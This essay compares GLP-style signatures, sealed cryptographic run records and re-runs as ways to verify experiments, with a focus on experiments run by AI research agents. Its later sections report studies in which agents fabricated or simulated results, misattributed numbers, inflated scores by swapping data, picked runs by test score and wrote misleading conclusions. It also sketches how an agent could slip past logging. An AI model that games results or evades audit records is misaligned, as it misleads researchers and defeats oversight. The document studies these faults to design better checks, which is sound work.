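Toxicologists have argued about this over bisphenol A, a chemical used in polycarbonate plastics and food-container coatings. By 2008, American and European regulators considered it safe at the levels people were exposed to. They relied mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm at low doses, and gave much less weight to hundreds of academic and government studies that found harm but had not followed GLP.

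Myers and colleagues objected that GLP governs record-keeping and does not ensure a good design, skilled staff or sensitive measurements. Two of the GLP studies included a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control, a substance with a known effect that shows whether an experiment can detect such effects. The oestrogen had no effect on the animals, and a US government panel judged both studies unusable.

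Rochelle Tyl, who directed the later GLP studies that regulators relied on, defended the system in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). Tyl points out that one of the critics had recommended the dose used for that positive control, and that nobody had managed to replicate the low-dose effect it was supposed to have. If Tyl is right, the two experiments may have worked. Complete records can't settle this, because the disagreement is about how the animals should have responded.

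The critics also noticed that the untreated mice in one of Tyl's studies had prostates weighing more than 70 mg, compared with about 40 mg elsewhere, and suspected that the laboratory had weighed other tissue along with the prostates. Tyl replied that the weights were within the published range and that the tissue slides showed no other tissue.

In a further exchange, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, reported that the published article gave the wrong age for the mice, about 14 weeks. Tyl told one hearing that they were six months old and another that they were five months old, and confirmed at the second that the article was wrong. GLP had not kept the mistake out of the journal. But the director signs the laboratory's final report, not the article, and the archived records should show the mice's actual age.

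Access to such records is the best argument for giving GLP studies more weight. Becker, Janus and colleagues, who worked for five industry associations, argue in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (2009) that regulators can audit the raw data from a GLP study but usually see only a summary of an academic one. They agree that GLP should not be the sole criterion.

The dispute can't show how often GLP studies are wrong, because it concerns a single chemical, and the GLP and non-GLP studies also differed in their methods and, for the most part, in who funded them. Vom Saal and Myers (2010) stress in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* that every industry-funded study found no low-dose effects. Funding may not be the whole explanation, since Tyl cites a GLP study funded by the Japanese health ministry that also found none. Schmidtsdorff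 and Strüh count 1,968 German inspections since 1990 but give no figures for what the inspectors found.

US agencies later tried to bring the two sides together in a programme called CLARITY-BPA. One laboratory ran a two-year rat study that followed the official test guidelines. The European Food Safety Authority's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* describes how university researchers made other measurements on rats raised in the same conditions, without knowing which doses the animals had received.

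The argument over bisphenol A continued. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* finds harm at the lowest dose in both parts of the programme. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* notes that regulators in North America, Australia and Asia still see no significant risk from the chemical in food. Official safety limits proposed since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000, according to *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*.

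### Signature and re-run compared

The table compares a signature under full GLP with a re-run by an artifact evaluation committee or a journal.

| | GLP-style signature | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | The signer accepts responsibility for the data and states how far the study followed the rules | The authors' code and data give results close to the reported ones |
| Who asserts it | The study director, with a separate statement from the quality assurance unit | A committee member or paid checker |
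| When | When approving the plan and when completing the report | After the experiment, and at conferences usually after the paper is accepted |
| How independent | The director runs the study, quality assurance works for the same laboratory, and government inspectors visit occasionally | The checker had no part in the study but depends on the authors' files and often on their help |
| Cost per study | Unknown, and mostly for record-keeping and inspections | From about eight hours of work at a political science journal to about 25 at SC21, plus computing |
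| Who answers for an error | The study director, by name | The authors, as for any paper, while the checker risks little |

A re-run is better evidence than a signature that the code produces the numbers, because someone other than the authors has seen it happen. But a signature can cover work that nobody can repeat, such as an experiment on a commercial language model that its owner has since withdrawn. Someone can still take responsibility for the records of the model's responses.

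A signature can also cover the whole study, including parts left out of the artifact. Suppose an agent trains fifty versions of a classifier and reports only the best. The code for that version may re-run perfectly without revealing the other forty-nine. Under GLP, the signed plan would specify how many versions to train, the archive would hold the results for all fifty, and the quality assurance unit would check for unauthorised changes.

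When a paper has ten authors, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for it. Under GLP, one person takes responsibility by signing, and knows that an inspector may ask to see the records, which gives that person a reason to look for mistakes before signing. The investigation that led to the Industrial Bio-Test convictions also led to the GLP rules, so the convictions are not evidence that this works.

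These advantages depend on inspections, quality assurance and the signer's own knowledge of the work. A conference could add a signature box to its submission form, but it has no inspectors, and most research groups have no quality assurance unit. If the signer has neither watched the agent's runs nor read its code, readers learn whom to blame for an error but have little more reason to trust the results.

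### A sealed record of the run

Part 11 also requires an audit trail, an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each record. In a "closed system", the people responsible for the records also control access to the system. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) calls instead for a sealed run record, with an outside party signing the log of each experiment. The record is meant to settle whether the code produced the published numbers, a question artifact evaluation leaves open.

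K-Veritas is a tool that records an experiment as it runs. A researcher puts its name in front of the usual command for training a model, and an observer program runs alongside the experiment. The observer records the settings, the hardware and what the experiment prints, including results such as accuracy. It also samples how hard the processor and GPU are working. The tool takes a cryptographic hash of the source files before and after the run.

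When the run ends, the observer computes a hash of the entire record and sends only this hash to a remote service. The service signs it with a key that the researcher never holds. Changing one character of the record afterwards would change its hash, so it would no longer match the signature. Anyone can check the match with the service's public key.

Keita and Homan require six properties of any such system, whoever builds it:

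| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Passivity | The observer does not change the computation |
| Data blindness | The observer never has access to the data set, so authors can keep it private |
| Execution-binding | The record links the results to a particular run, with hardware activity to match |
| Tamper-evidence | Any later change to the record is detectable |
| Author-key separation | The signing key belongs to a party with no stake in the paper |
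| Independent verifiability | Anyone can check the record without trusting the author |

They also state the guarantee mathematically. Let R be the record that the observer made and R* a different one that an author tries to pass off with a signature σ*. Then

Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

where ε_sig is the probability of forging a signature and ε_hash the probability of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. The formula covers changes to the record after the observer has made it, but gives no protection if someone tricks the observer into making a false record in the first place. The service can't notice such a trick by reading the record, because it receives only the hash.

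One public record, an example of what readers would get, covers a run of 2 hours and 23 minutes that trained a language model with 15 million parameters. It gives the final validation error as 1.1907, shows that GPU use reached 99%, and states that this was the only run in the session.

Another covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds. The observer measured no processor time or GPU activity, and reported too little data to judge whether the activity was consistent with a real computation. Keita and Homan consider this disclosure a strength. But a script that calculates a paper's final figures from saved outputs can be just as quick, so execution-binding may be weakest for the numbers that readers see.

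### Which attacks does it stop?

Keita and Homan are open about what their design cannot prevent.

| Attack | Does a sealed record stop it? |
|---|---|
| Inventing or altering numbers in the paper | Yes, if someone compares the paper with the record |
| Editing the log after the run | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| Running an experiment many times and reporting the best result | Partly: the record counts all runs made under the observer, including failed ones, but not runs made without it |
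| Printing chosen numbers without training a model | Only crude attempts, where hardware activity does not fit the claim |
| Altering the operating system or faking the hardware | No |
| Stealing the service's signing key | No, and the thief could then sign anything |

The K-Veritas paper argues that a sealed record makes cheating harder, even if determined cheats can find a way round it. Fabricating a result now takes only a text editor, whereas with a sealed record it would take real computation or a compromised operating system. This is a fair argument about a person who is short of time, but an agent with full control of a machine might find such workarounds much easier. The record would therefore be safer if the observer ran somewhere the agent could not reach. The planned next step for K-Veritas is to have the hardware itself certify the record.

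Even an accurate record shows only that the run happened. If a program trains a model on the test questions by mistake, the observer will record the inflated score. Keita and Homan acknowledge that verifying the numbers doesn't fix a poor experiment. The record also doesn't replace a GLP-style signature, because the service that signs it vouches for the log but takes no responsibility for the study.

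A GLP-style signature could make re-runs more informative. A reviewer could compare hashes to confirm that the archived code is the code that ran. If the re-run then gave a different answer, the reviewer could rule out a version mix-up and check the recorded settings and hardware for the cause.

### Should conferences require it?

Keita and Homan want conferences to offer sealed records as an option first, then to expect them, and finally to require them for all empirical papers. They estimate that this would take three to eight years.

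Some reviewers and authors will object to the extra work. Keita and Homan answer that researchers only have to add a prefix to a command, which they compare to adding a logging library, but they don't report how much time or computing it takes. Others may feel that the requirement punishes honest researchers for the misconduct of a few. The reply is that it protects honest researchers, because readers can't currently tell their results from invented ones.

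For companies that don't want to reveal their hardware or software, Keita and Homan suggest a minimal record containing only the final results, times, software versions and random seeds. This would make it easier for them to take part, but without data on hardware activity, readers could not check whether the claimed training had left the expected traces.

They also consider whether pre-registration, in which researchers submit their plan before running the experiment, already solves the problem. They say the two are complementary, because a plan does not tie the reported numbers to a run. Pre-registration also serves part of the purpose of the plan that a GLP study director signs, and would help prevent selective reporting.

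The objection they take most seriously is that a single signing service would have too much power over which results count as legitimate. In response, they propose an independent non-profit organisation, an open standard and eventually several services. The signed record would also be advisory, so a conference could still accept a paper without one. That is hard to reconcile with the final stage of their proposal, in which papers without a record face rejection or additional scrutiny.

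Keita and Homan recommend a requirement that their own tool, K-Veritas, is the first to meet, and it is the only approach in their comparison that satisfies every criterion. They report no trial in which outsiders tried to fool it, and its public registry held only 43 records when they wrote. They also overstate the case against artifact evaluation by citing the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues as finding no significant improvement in whether artifacts worked, although the study did not test this. These problems don't undermine the basic design, which uses standard cryptography, but conferences would need independent tests before relying on the tool.

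### Recording what an agent does

A record of one training run leaves out most of what an agent does during an experiment, such as editing code, choosing data and deciding which runs to keep. Keita and Homan therefore extend the idea to the agent's actions. Before a session starts, someone lists the kinds of action the log must include, such as file changes, messages and calls to other programs. The service signs this list so that nobody can shorten it later.

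Each designated action then gets an entry recording which agent acted, what went in and what came out. The entries form a chain. The link for entry number j is a hash of that entry combined with the previous link:

ℓ_j = Hash(e_j ∥ ℓ_{j−1})

Deleting, altering or moving an entry changes its link and every later one. The service signs the last link when the session closes, and anyone checking the chain can find the first entry that fails the check. If an agent starts other agents, the log also shows which agent did what.

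The log must not depend on the agent's cooperation, because a faulty agent or a dishonest operator could skip an entry. K-Veritas places a recorder between the agent and its tools, and the recorder has to save an entry for each action before the action can take effect.

This gives the person who signs for an agent's work something to inspect, much as a study director can consult laboratory notebooks. How much the signer can learn from it depends on the list of designated actions. If the list covers changing files but not reading them, an agent could look up the test answers without leaving an entry. A single entry for running a script may also cover thousands of steps, and someone would have to read the code to find out what they did.

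## Which faults in agent-run experiments would a re-run expose?

A re-run exposes faults that make the paper's numbers differ from the code's output, but it repeats any fault in the code itself.

The table shows which checks would find seven faults that can make an agent's results invalid. A signature alone exposes none of them, so the signature column assumes full GLP, including the signed plan and the quality assurance unit. The next column assumes that someone compares the paper with the sealed run record. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a model's starting values, so a fresh seed gives a slightly different run. The entries assume that nobody has tried to hide the faults, since an agent or person trying to deceive could defeat many of these checks.

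| Fault | GLP-style signature | Sealed run record | Re-run of the same code | Re-run with fresh seeds or data | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that no run produced | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a script makes them up | Yes, with the same exception | Mainly if a script makes them up |
| Numbers from a different configuration | Yes | Yes, if the comparison covers settings | Only if the code does what the paper describes | Only if the code does what the paper describes | Often |
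| Best of many runs reported as typical | Yes, if the plan fixed the number of runs | Partly | No, if the seed is fixed | Usually, with fresh seeds | Rarely |
| Test data in the training set | No | No | No | Yes, but only with fresh data | Usually |
| Unsuitable metric | Only a switch from the planned metric | No | No | Rarely | Yes, by someone who knows the field |
| Code that satisfies the scoring script without doing the task | No | Rarely | No | Sometimes, with fresh data | Yes, by someone who knows the task |
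| Conclusion that the numbers do not support | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Rarely |

### Numbers that no run produced

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops for *MLR-Bench* and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment. The logs suggest this happened because the agent tended to generate plausible results when a program crashed or needed missing software, even if instructed not to fabricate anything.

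Ten tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%), and the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025.

If an agent types invented numbers straight into the paper, a re-run exposes them because no code produces them. But in the case that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the agent's code simulated the results. Anyone who runs such a script with the same seed will get the published numbers, so a committee that checks only the output could award the Reproduced badge. Someone who reads the script should quickly see that it never trains a model.

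Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied three newer agents. Each agent wrote 39 papers on 13 computer science topics, and two of the researchers inspected every paper and the files behind it. The reported results or settings did not match the files in 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. These figures include invented results and real results that were described incorrectly. Kimi Code sometimes reported results for existing methods that it had never run. A re-run would expose this because the code for those methods would be missing.

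*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which the researchers read all the code the agents had committed and the raw record of their calls to language models, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects can't establish a rate, but together with the 5% for Codex they suggest that fabrication depends heavily on the agent.

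### Numbers from a different configuration

Agents may now invent numbers less often than they put real ones in the wrong place. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. An AI judge found that only 21 of the 135 submissions met its integrity criteria.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 158 were results that matched their source, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 53 were results that lacked support. Only six of the unsupported results had no source at all. The other 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers had a wrong source. A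 rough calculation from their weighted figures suggests that a quarter to a third of all the results in these papers lacked support.

One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that figure was the baseline's. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57 that was actually the time in seconds one step took. A re-run would immediately expose the wrong multiplier. It would expose the wrong fidelity only if the proposed method's actual fidelity differed from 0.9992 by more than the tolerance.

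Anyone comparing a paper with a sealed run record has to check what each number refers to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a check that only searches the agent's files for the value accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of those numbers appear somewhere in the files.

A re-run is much less useful when the code departs from the paper's description. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found papers that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria that compared the paper with the code. Running the 320-round program again reproduces the paper's result, even though the paper misstates the number of rounds.

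In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) invented a task that no model could have seen before, in which a program sorts strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program tested on the supplied data without access to those labels could hardly score above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2, an automated research system, scored 100% in two of the ten runs with the 80% ceiling, and 97.48% and 100% in two of the ten with the 70% ceiling. It had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or with data it had generated, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. Re-running its code would give the same inflated scores, but running the program on the supplied data would lower them.

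Agents differ widely here too. In *Into the Unknown*, OpenAI's astra-6 failed none of the criteria that compared paper and code, while six of the nine agents failed between 56% and 84% of them. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also an OpenAI model, which might raise suspicions of favouritism, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions. It also ranked OpenAI's agents first. But it passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while the official judge passed six, so the figure of 21 out of 135 depends a good deal on the judge.

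### The best of many runs

Suppose an agent trains the same model 20 times with different seeds. If the model's accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best run will typically reach about 82%. If the agent reports 82% and supplies the seed for that run, the result will pass a re-run because the same seed reproduces the lucky result. A checker who tries five new seeds will probably get an average near 80%.

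Luo and colleagues tested whether research systems are prone to this kind of selection. They took five versions of an experiment, ranked by their scores in training, validation and testing, and recorded which one the system took forward. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the best version in training and validation had the worst test score. A sound procedure would still select the same version, because researchers should not use test scores to choose a model.

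| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems shifted towards choosing the versions that had done well on the test. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst version in nearly half of 200 trials, although it had never chosen that version with the original scores.

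Agents also select results in more ordinary ways. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each data set and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher removed the disallowed selection. The *Into the Unknown* judge, by contrast, recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the criteria that covered it. Its rubric includes whether a paper reports all its seeds, and the organisers had to add that "seeds" meant random number seeds, not the "seed lasers" in a plasma experiment.

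An agent can also choose among methods of analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data and question but different personas, and they reached different, often opposing, conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. On an immigration data set that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams with different ideologies. Most of the individual analyses were defensible, so neither re-running the reported analysis nor reading its code would reveal a fault. The paper proposes having agents carry out many plausible analyses and checking where the reported one falls among them.

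### Test data in the training set

A machine-learning test is supposed to measure how a model does on examples it has not seen. If some test examples leak into the training set, the model can memorise them, and its score rises without any improvement in the method.

An agent building a classifier for bird photographs might write a program that adds mirror-image copies to get more training data, and only then splits the collection into a training set and a test set of 1,000 images. Suppose that, as a result, 400 of the test images have a mirror image in the training set. If the model gets all 400 right and 80% of the other 600, or 480, it would score 880 out of 1,000, or 88%.

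An existing method without this fault scores 83%. The paper reports that the agent's method scores five percentage points higher, but on new photographs the agent's method scores three points lower than the existing one.

| Check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published result | 88.0% |
| Re-run with the same code, data and seed | 88.0% |
| Re-run with fresh seeds | About 88% |
| Re-run on 1,000 newly collected photographs | About 80% |
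| Re-run after someone reads the code and corrects the split | About 80% |

The plain re-run reproduces the inflated score exactly. New random seeds change which photographs leak, but about the same number still do. A sealed run record would show that the run did produce the 88%, and a study director could sign off on it in good faith.

More generally, if a share *p* of the test set has leaked, and the model gets every leaked example and a share *a* of the others right, then

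measured accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*

The inflation is *p*(1 − *a*), which grows linearly with the amount of leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) trained models to find security flaws in code, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data. On all three data sets, the models' F1 score, a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, also rose almost linearly with leakage.

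Most of the evidence on how common leakage is comes from research done by people. *Chasing Shadows* reports it in 57% of the papers it considered on the security uses and risks of large language models. Keita and Homan cite a survey that found leakage errors in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Luo and colleagues looked for leakage in 40 runs of their two systems and found that neither had trained on the test data. However, their task came with training and test data already separated, and an agent that has to make its own split has more opportunity to get it wrong.

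Reading the code is usually enough to find a faulty split between training and test data, but it won't show whether a language model saw the test questions in its original training data, which its developer often does not disclose. Only test questions written after that training would rule that out.

### Unsuitable metrics and incomplete scoring scripts

A re-run calculates the same metric as the original, so it cannot show that the metric is a poor choice. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a task in which an image classifier has to learn new classes one after another without forgetting earlier ones. The score is a running average of accuracy on all the classes so far. A classifier that learns nothing new has nothing to forget, and it scores about as well as InfLoRA, a published method. The score is correct and repeatable, but it can't distinguish remembering old classes from failing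 to learn new ones.

Agents can also choose metrics for poor reasons. Luo and colleagues gave their systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one would look better. They found no sign that the systems favored that one. But when one of the measures came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the order was reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both and used its own measure. A plan signed in advance would expose such a substitution, but not a planned metric that was unsuitable from the start.

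A scoring script can have a similar weakness. Suppose an agent has to write a fast sorting program, and the script checks only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A program that returns a list of zeros passes and runs very fast. It will pass again in a re-run, even on fresh data, because the script never checks whether the output contains the original numbers. Fresh data would help expose a program that had stored the answers to particular test cases.

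A reader of the code would notice the zeros immediately, but real cases can be harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* distinguishes tricks that would work on almost any task, such as altering the scoring program, from those that exploit how one task is measured. A reader has to know what real progress on the task looks like to recognise the second kind. Obvious shortcuts seem rare in some settings. Submissions to *Into the Unknown* failed only 1% of the criteria on hard-coded values (results written directly into the code).

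### Conclusions that the numbers do not support

Kosmos is an AI system that analyses a data set, reads the literature and writes a report. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists could not see the system's code, so they did their own analysis or searched the literature. This is a stronger test than a re-run.

Evaluators of three Kosmos reports could reproduce 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those about the literature. Only 57.9% of the statements that combined the two into an interpretation were accurate. The percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19, so the last figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Kosmos's developers ran the study and chose the three reports as representative. Still, the pattern is plausible. A re-run would check only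 the analyses, which were already the most reliable part.

One of the system's better reports drew too strong a conclusion from a correct analysis. Kosmos studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and its findings closely matched those of a human team. It then concluded that the animals were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. But the data included only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and telling recycling from new production would take measurements over time. Re-running the analysis would give the same amounts and still not show which was happening.

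A re-run alone would not expose a conclusion that contradicts the agent's own results. *RIDAR* (2026) describes an agent that combined several image models to diagnose plant diseases. To see whether its choice of models was stable, the agent repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of its data. It selected one model in 38 of the resamples, another in 25 and a third in 22. It later added a fourth model without repeating the test. Its report nevertheless said that the selected core of models had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, which was true only of the first model. A re-run would produce the same counts, but someone would still have to compare them with the report, as a GLP quality assurance unit might.

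Misleading reporting was the most common type of fault in *RIDAR*, accounting for 1,541 of 3,964 findings (39%). One run can contribute several findings, so the share of runs with misleading reporting may differ.

Agents may also base broad claims on too little evidence. Zhang and colleagues judged about half of their 117 papers to be underpowered, for example because the agent had used one small data set or a single seed. Codex had the fewest mismatches between paper and files, but 41% of its papers were still underpowered. It often acknowledged that these were pilot studies, but their research questions remained unanswered. Running the experiments with more seeds or data could show whether such results are reliable.

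### Does it help to see the logs and code?

The best comparison comes from Luo and colleagues, who had the same AI classifier look for four faults, both with and without access to the logs and code. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
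| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data in the training set | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection of the best result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The classifier did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Access to the logs and code helped most with leakage, but the researchers had planted many of the leakage errors, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

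Even with everything available, the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, a conference checking 100 projects would catch about eight of the ten faulty ones and wrongly flag 27 others. A person would then have to examine 35 projects to find the eight, so the classifier is better for choosing which papers to read closely than for rejecting papers.

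Two other studies suggest the same but are harder to interpret. In *MLR-Bench*, human experts spotted some invented results because they were implausible, such as random guessing that scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs found more invented results. Zhang and colleagues report that average review scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale when reviewers could inspect the files. In both studies, the reviewers and the material both differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the logs and code.

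Many developers of research agents do not release everything needed for such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, reports that 83% come with their code but only 38% with the seeds and records of their runs. Without these seeds and records, an outsider may be able to run the code but cannot repeat the original run or find out how many attempts came before it.

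## How close must a re-run come, and what would it cost?

Suppose an agent reports that its new training method reaches 92.8% accuracy, against 92.0% for the usual method. Someone re-runs both and gets 92.3% for the new method and 92.4% for the usual one. The gain of 0.8 percentage points has disappeared, but this could happen even if the agent did everything right, because training results vary from run to run. The checker needs to know how much they vary before deciding whether the figures agree.

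### Why the same code gives different results

The most familiar cause of variation between runs is the seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares small language models that differed only in their starting values, only in data order, or in both. The standard deviations of their final loss, a measure of prediction error, were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. Either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together.

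On benchmarks, this variation can be larger than the differences researchers want to measure. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve a language model by training it further. Most of its standard deviations over three seeds are between one and three points. The largest is 6.9 points, on a coding test of the models that OpenAI's Codex trained. Those models averaged 1.2 points below the model Codex started from, which means little with so much variation. Claude Code's final models averaged 5.5 points above the starting model, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so that gain is probably real.

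*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had compared training recipes without checking how much one recipe's results varied between runs. When the team changed only the seed, the variation was roughly twice the ±3.4-point error from testing on 1,000 questions. The team admitted it had reported "differences finer than our ruler could resolve".

Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can change the result. In single precision (32 bits per number), adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero, but doing the subtraction first gives 10⁻⁶. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this example in *DASH*. They explain that a GPU splits a long sum among many processing units. In the fastest method, each unit adds its share as soon as it finishes, so the order can differ between two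 runs on the same machine.

These tiny differences can change what a language model writes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had four models always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which should produce the same output every time. They varied only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many questions the model processed at once. Across the 12 set-ups, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on a 30-problem mathematics contest and 1.04 points on a 500-problem benchmark.

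The cause was usually a near-tie between two tokens. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. A different word early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different answer. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to zero on the contest and 0.12 on the larger benchmark.

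Hardware and software libraries also add variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, the models generated different text on at least two of the GPU types. Libraries often time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this timing test on the same GPU, a different version was selected for one of nine matrix sizes.

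Most machine-learning libraries offer a deterministic mode, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that it guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same software environment, so a library update or a different GPU can change the result. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

An experiment that uses a model through a company's interface is even harder to repeat. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the same open-weight model performs differently from one provider to another, and that answers from OpenAI's interface sometimes diverged even with a fixed seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives one reason: a server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added.

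Some apparent hardware differences have simpler explanations. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for the Llama 3.2 models includes the current date. Runs on different days therefore used different prompts, and their outputs differed on up to 37.6% of the problems where they would otherwise have matched.

### Exact repetition and its price

Engineers can now make training repeat bit for bit, and the overhead depends mostly on how much the checker's machine may differ from the author's. If the two machines are set up identically, the overhead can be small. A comparison in *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 2% for Megatron Core, a library for training large models. Some individual operations slow down more. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic mode of one widely used program slows part of training by up to 37.9%, although better scheduling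 recovers some of the loss.

Rhyner and colleagues wanted to get the same bits regardless of how many GPUs were used or who made them. Fixing the order of additions is not enough, because manufacturers round intermediate results differently. Their system, CertiSum, uses four-bit numbers, which are so coarse that the GPU can often add their products without rounding. It checks for rounding and recomputes the result exactly if it can't rule rounding out. In a test of 200 training steps, an NVIDIA and an AMD machine produced identical models.

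Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model, OPEN-1B, so that anyone can repeat any step of the training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor. They make every machine add numbers in the same order and round the way the least capable machine does.

| Example | What stays identical | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated training runs on the same set-up | 2% more time |
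| CertiSum | Training across GPU numbers and two manufacturers | 12% to 61% more time per step on larger inputs, 15% to 77% on smaller ones |
| OPEN-1B | Training across GPUs and ordinary processors | Five to seven times as long |

Exact repetition is also possible for very large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic end to end. For running trained models, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a method that gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs with a slowdown of about 61.5%, which later work reduced to about 34%.

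If an experiment can be repeated exactly, the tolerance for a re-run with the same seed is zero. Any difference in the results means that the code, data or settings were not the same, so the checker doesn't have to decide whether two numbers are close enough. But an exact re-run also repeats any luck in the original seed. To find out whether one method is better than another, the checker needs new seeds and a nonzero tolerance.

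### How wide should the tolerance be?

If *s* is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of *s*√2, because their variances add. If the results are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same method will differ by less than 1.96 × *s*√2 in 95% of cases. With *s* = 0.5 points, that is about 1.4 points. One run per method therefore can't confirm a gain of 0.8 points, because two runs of the same method often differ by that much.

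Averaging over more seeds makes the margin smaller. With *m* seeds for each method, it is

margin = 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*m*)

| Seeds per method | Margin when *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 points |
| 3 | 0.80 points |
| 4 | 0.69 points |
| 5 | 0.62 points |
| 7 | 0.52 points |
| 10 | 0.44 points |

The margin falls below 0.8 only with four or more seeds. With four, a method that is truly 0.8 points better would show a gain above the margin only about 62% of the time. With seven, it would do so about 85% of the time. These figures also assume that the checker already knows *s*. A checker who estimates *s* from the same few runs needs a larger number from the *t*-distribution in place of 1.96, and therefore at least five seeds to bring the margin below 0.8.

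In the opening example, the agent reported a gain of 0.8 points from one run of each method, and the re-run gave a loss of 0.1. The comparison uses four single runs, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.5 × √4, or about 2 points. The results differ by only 0.9 points, so the re-run doesn't contradict the paper. It doesn't support the claim either, and only running more seeds can settle the matter.

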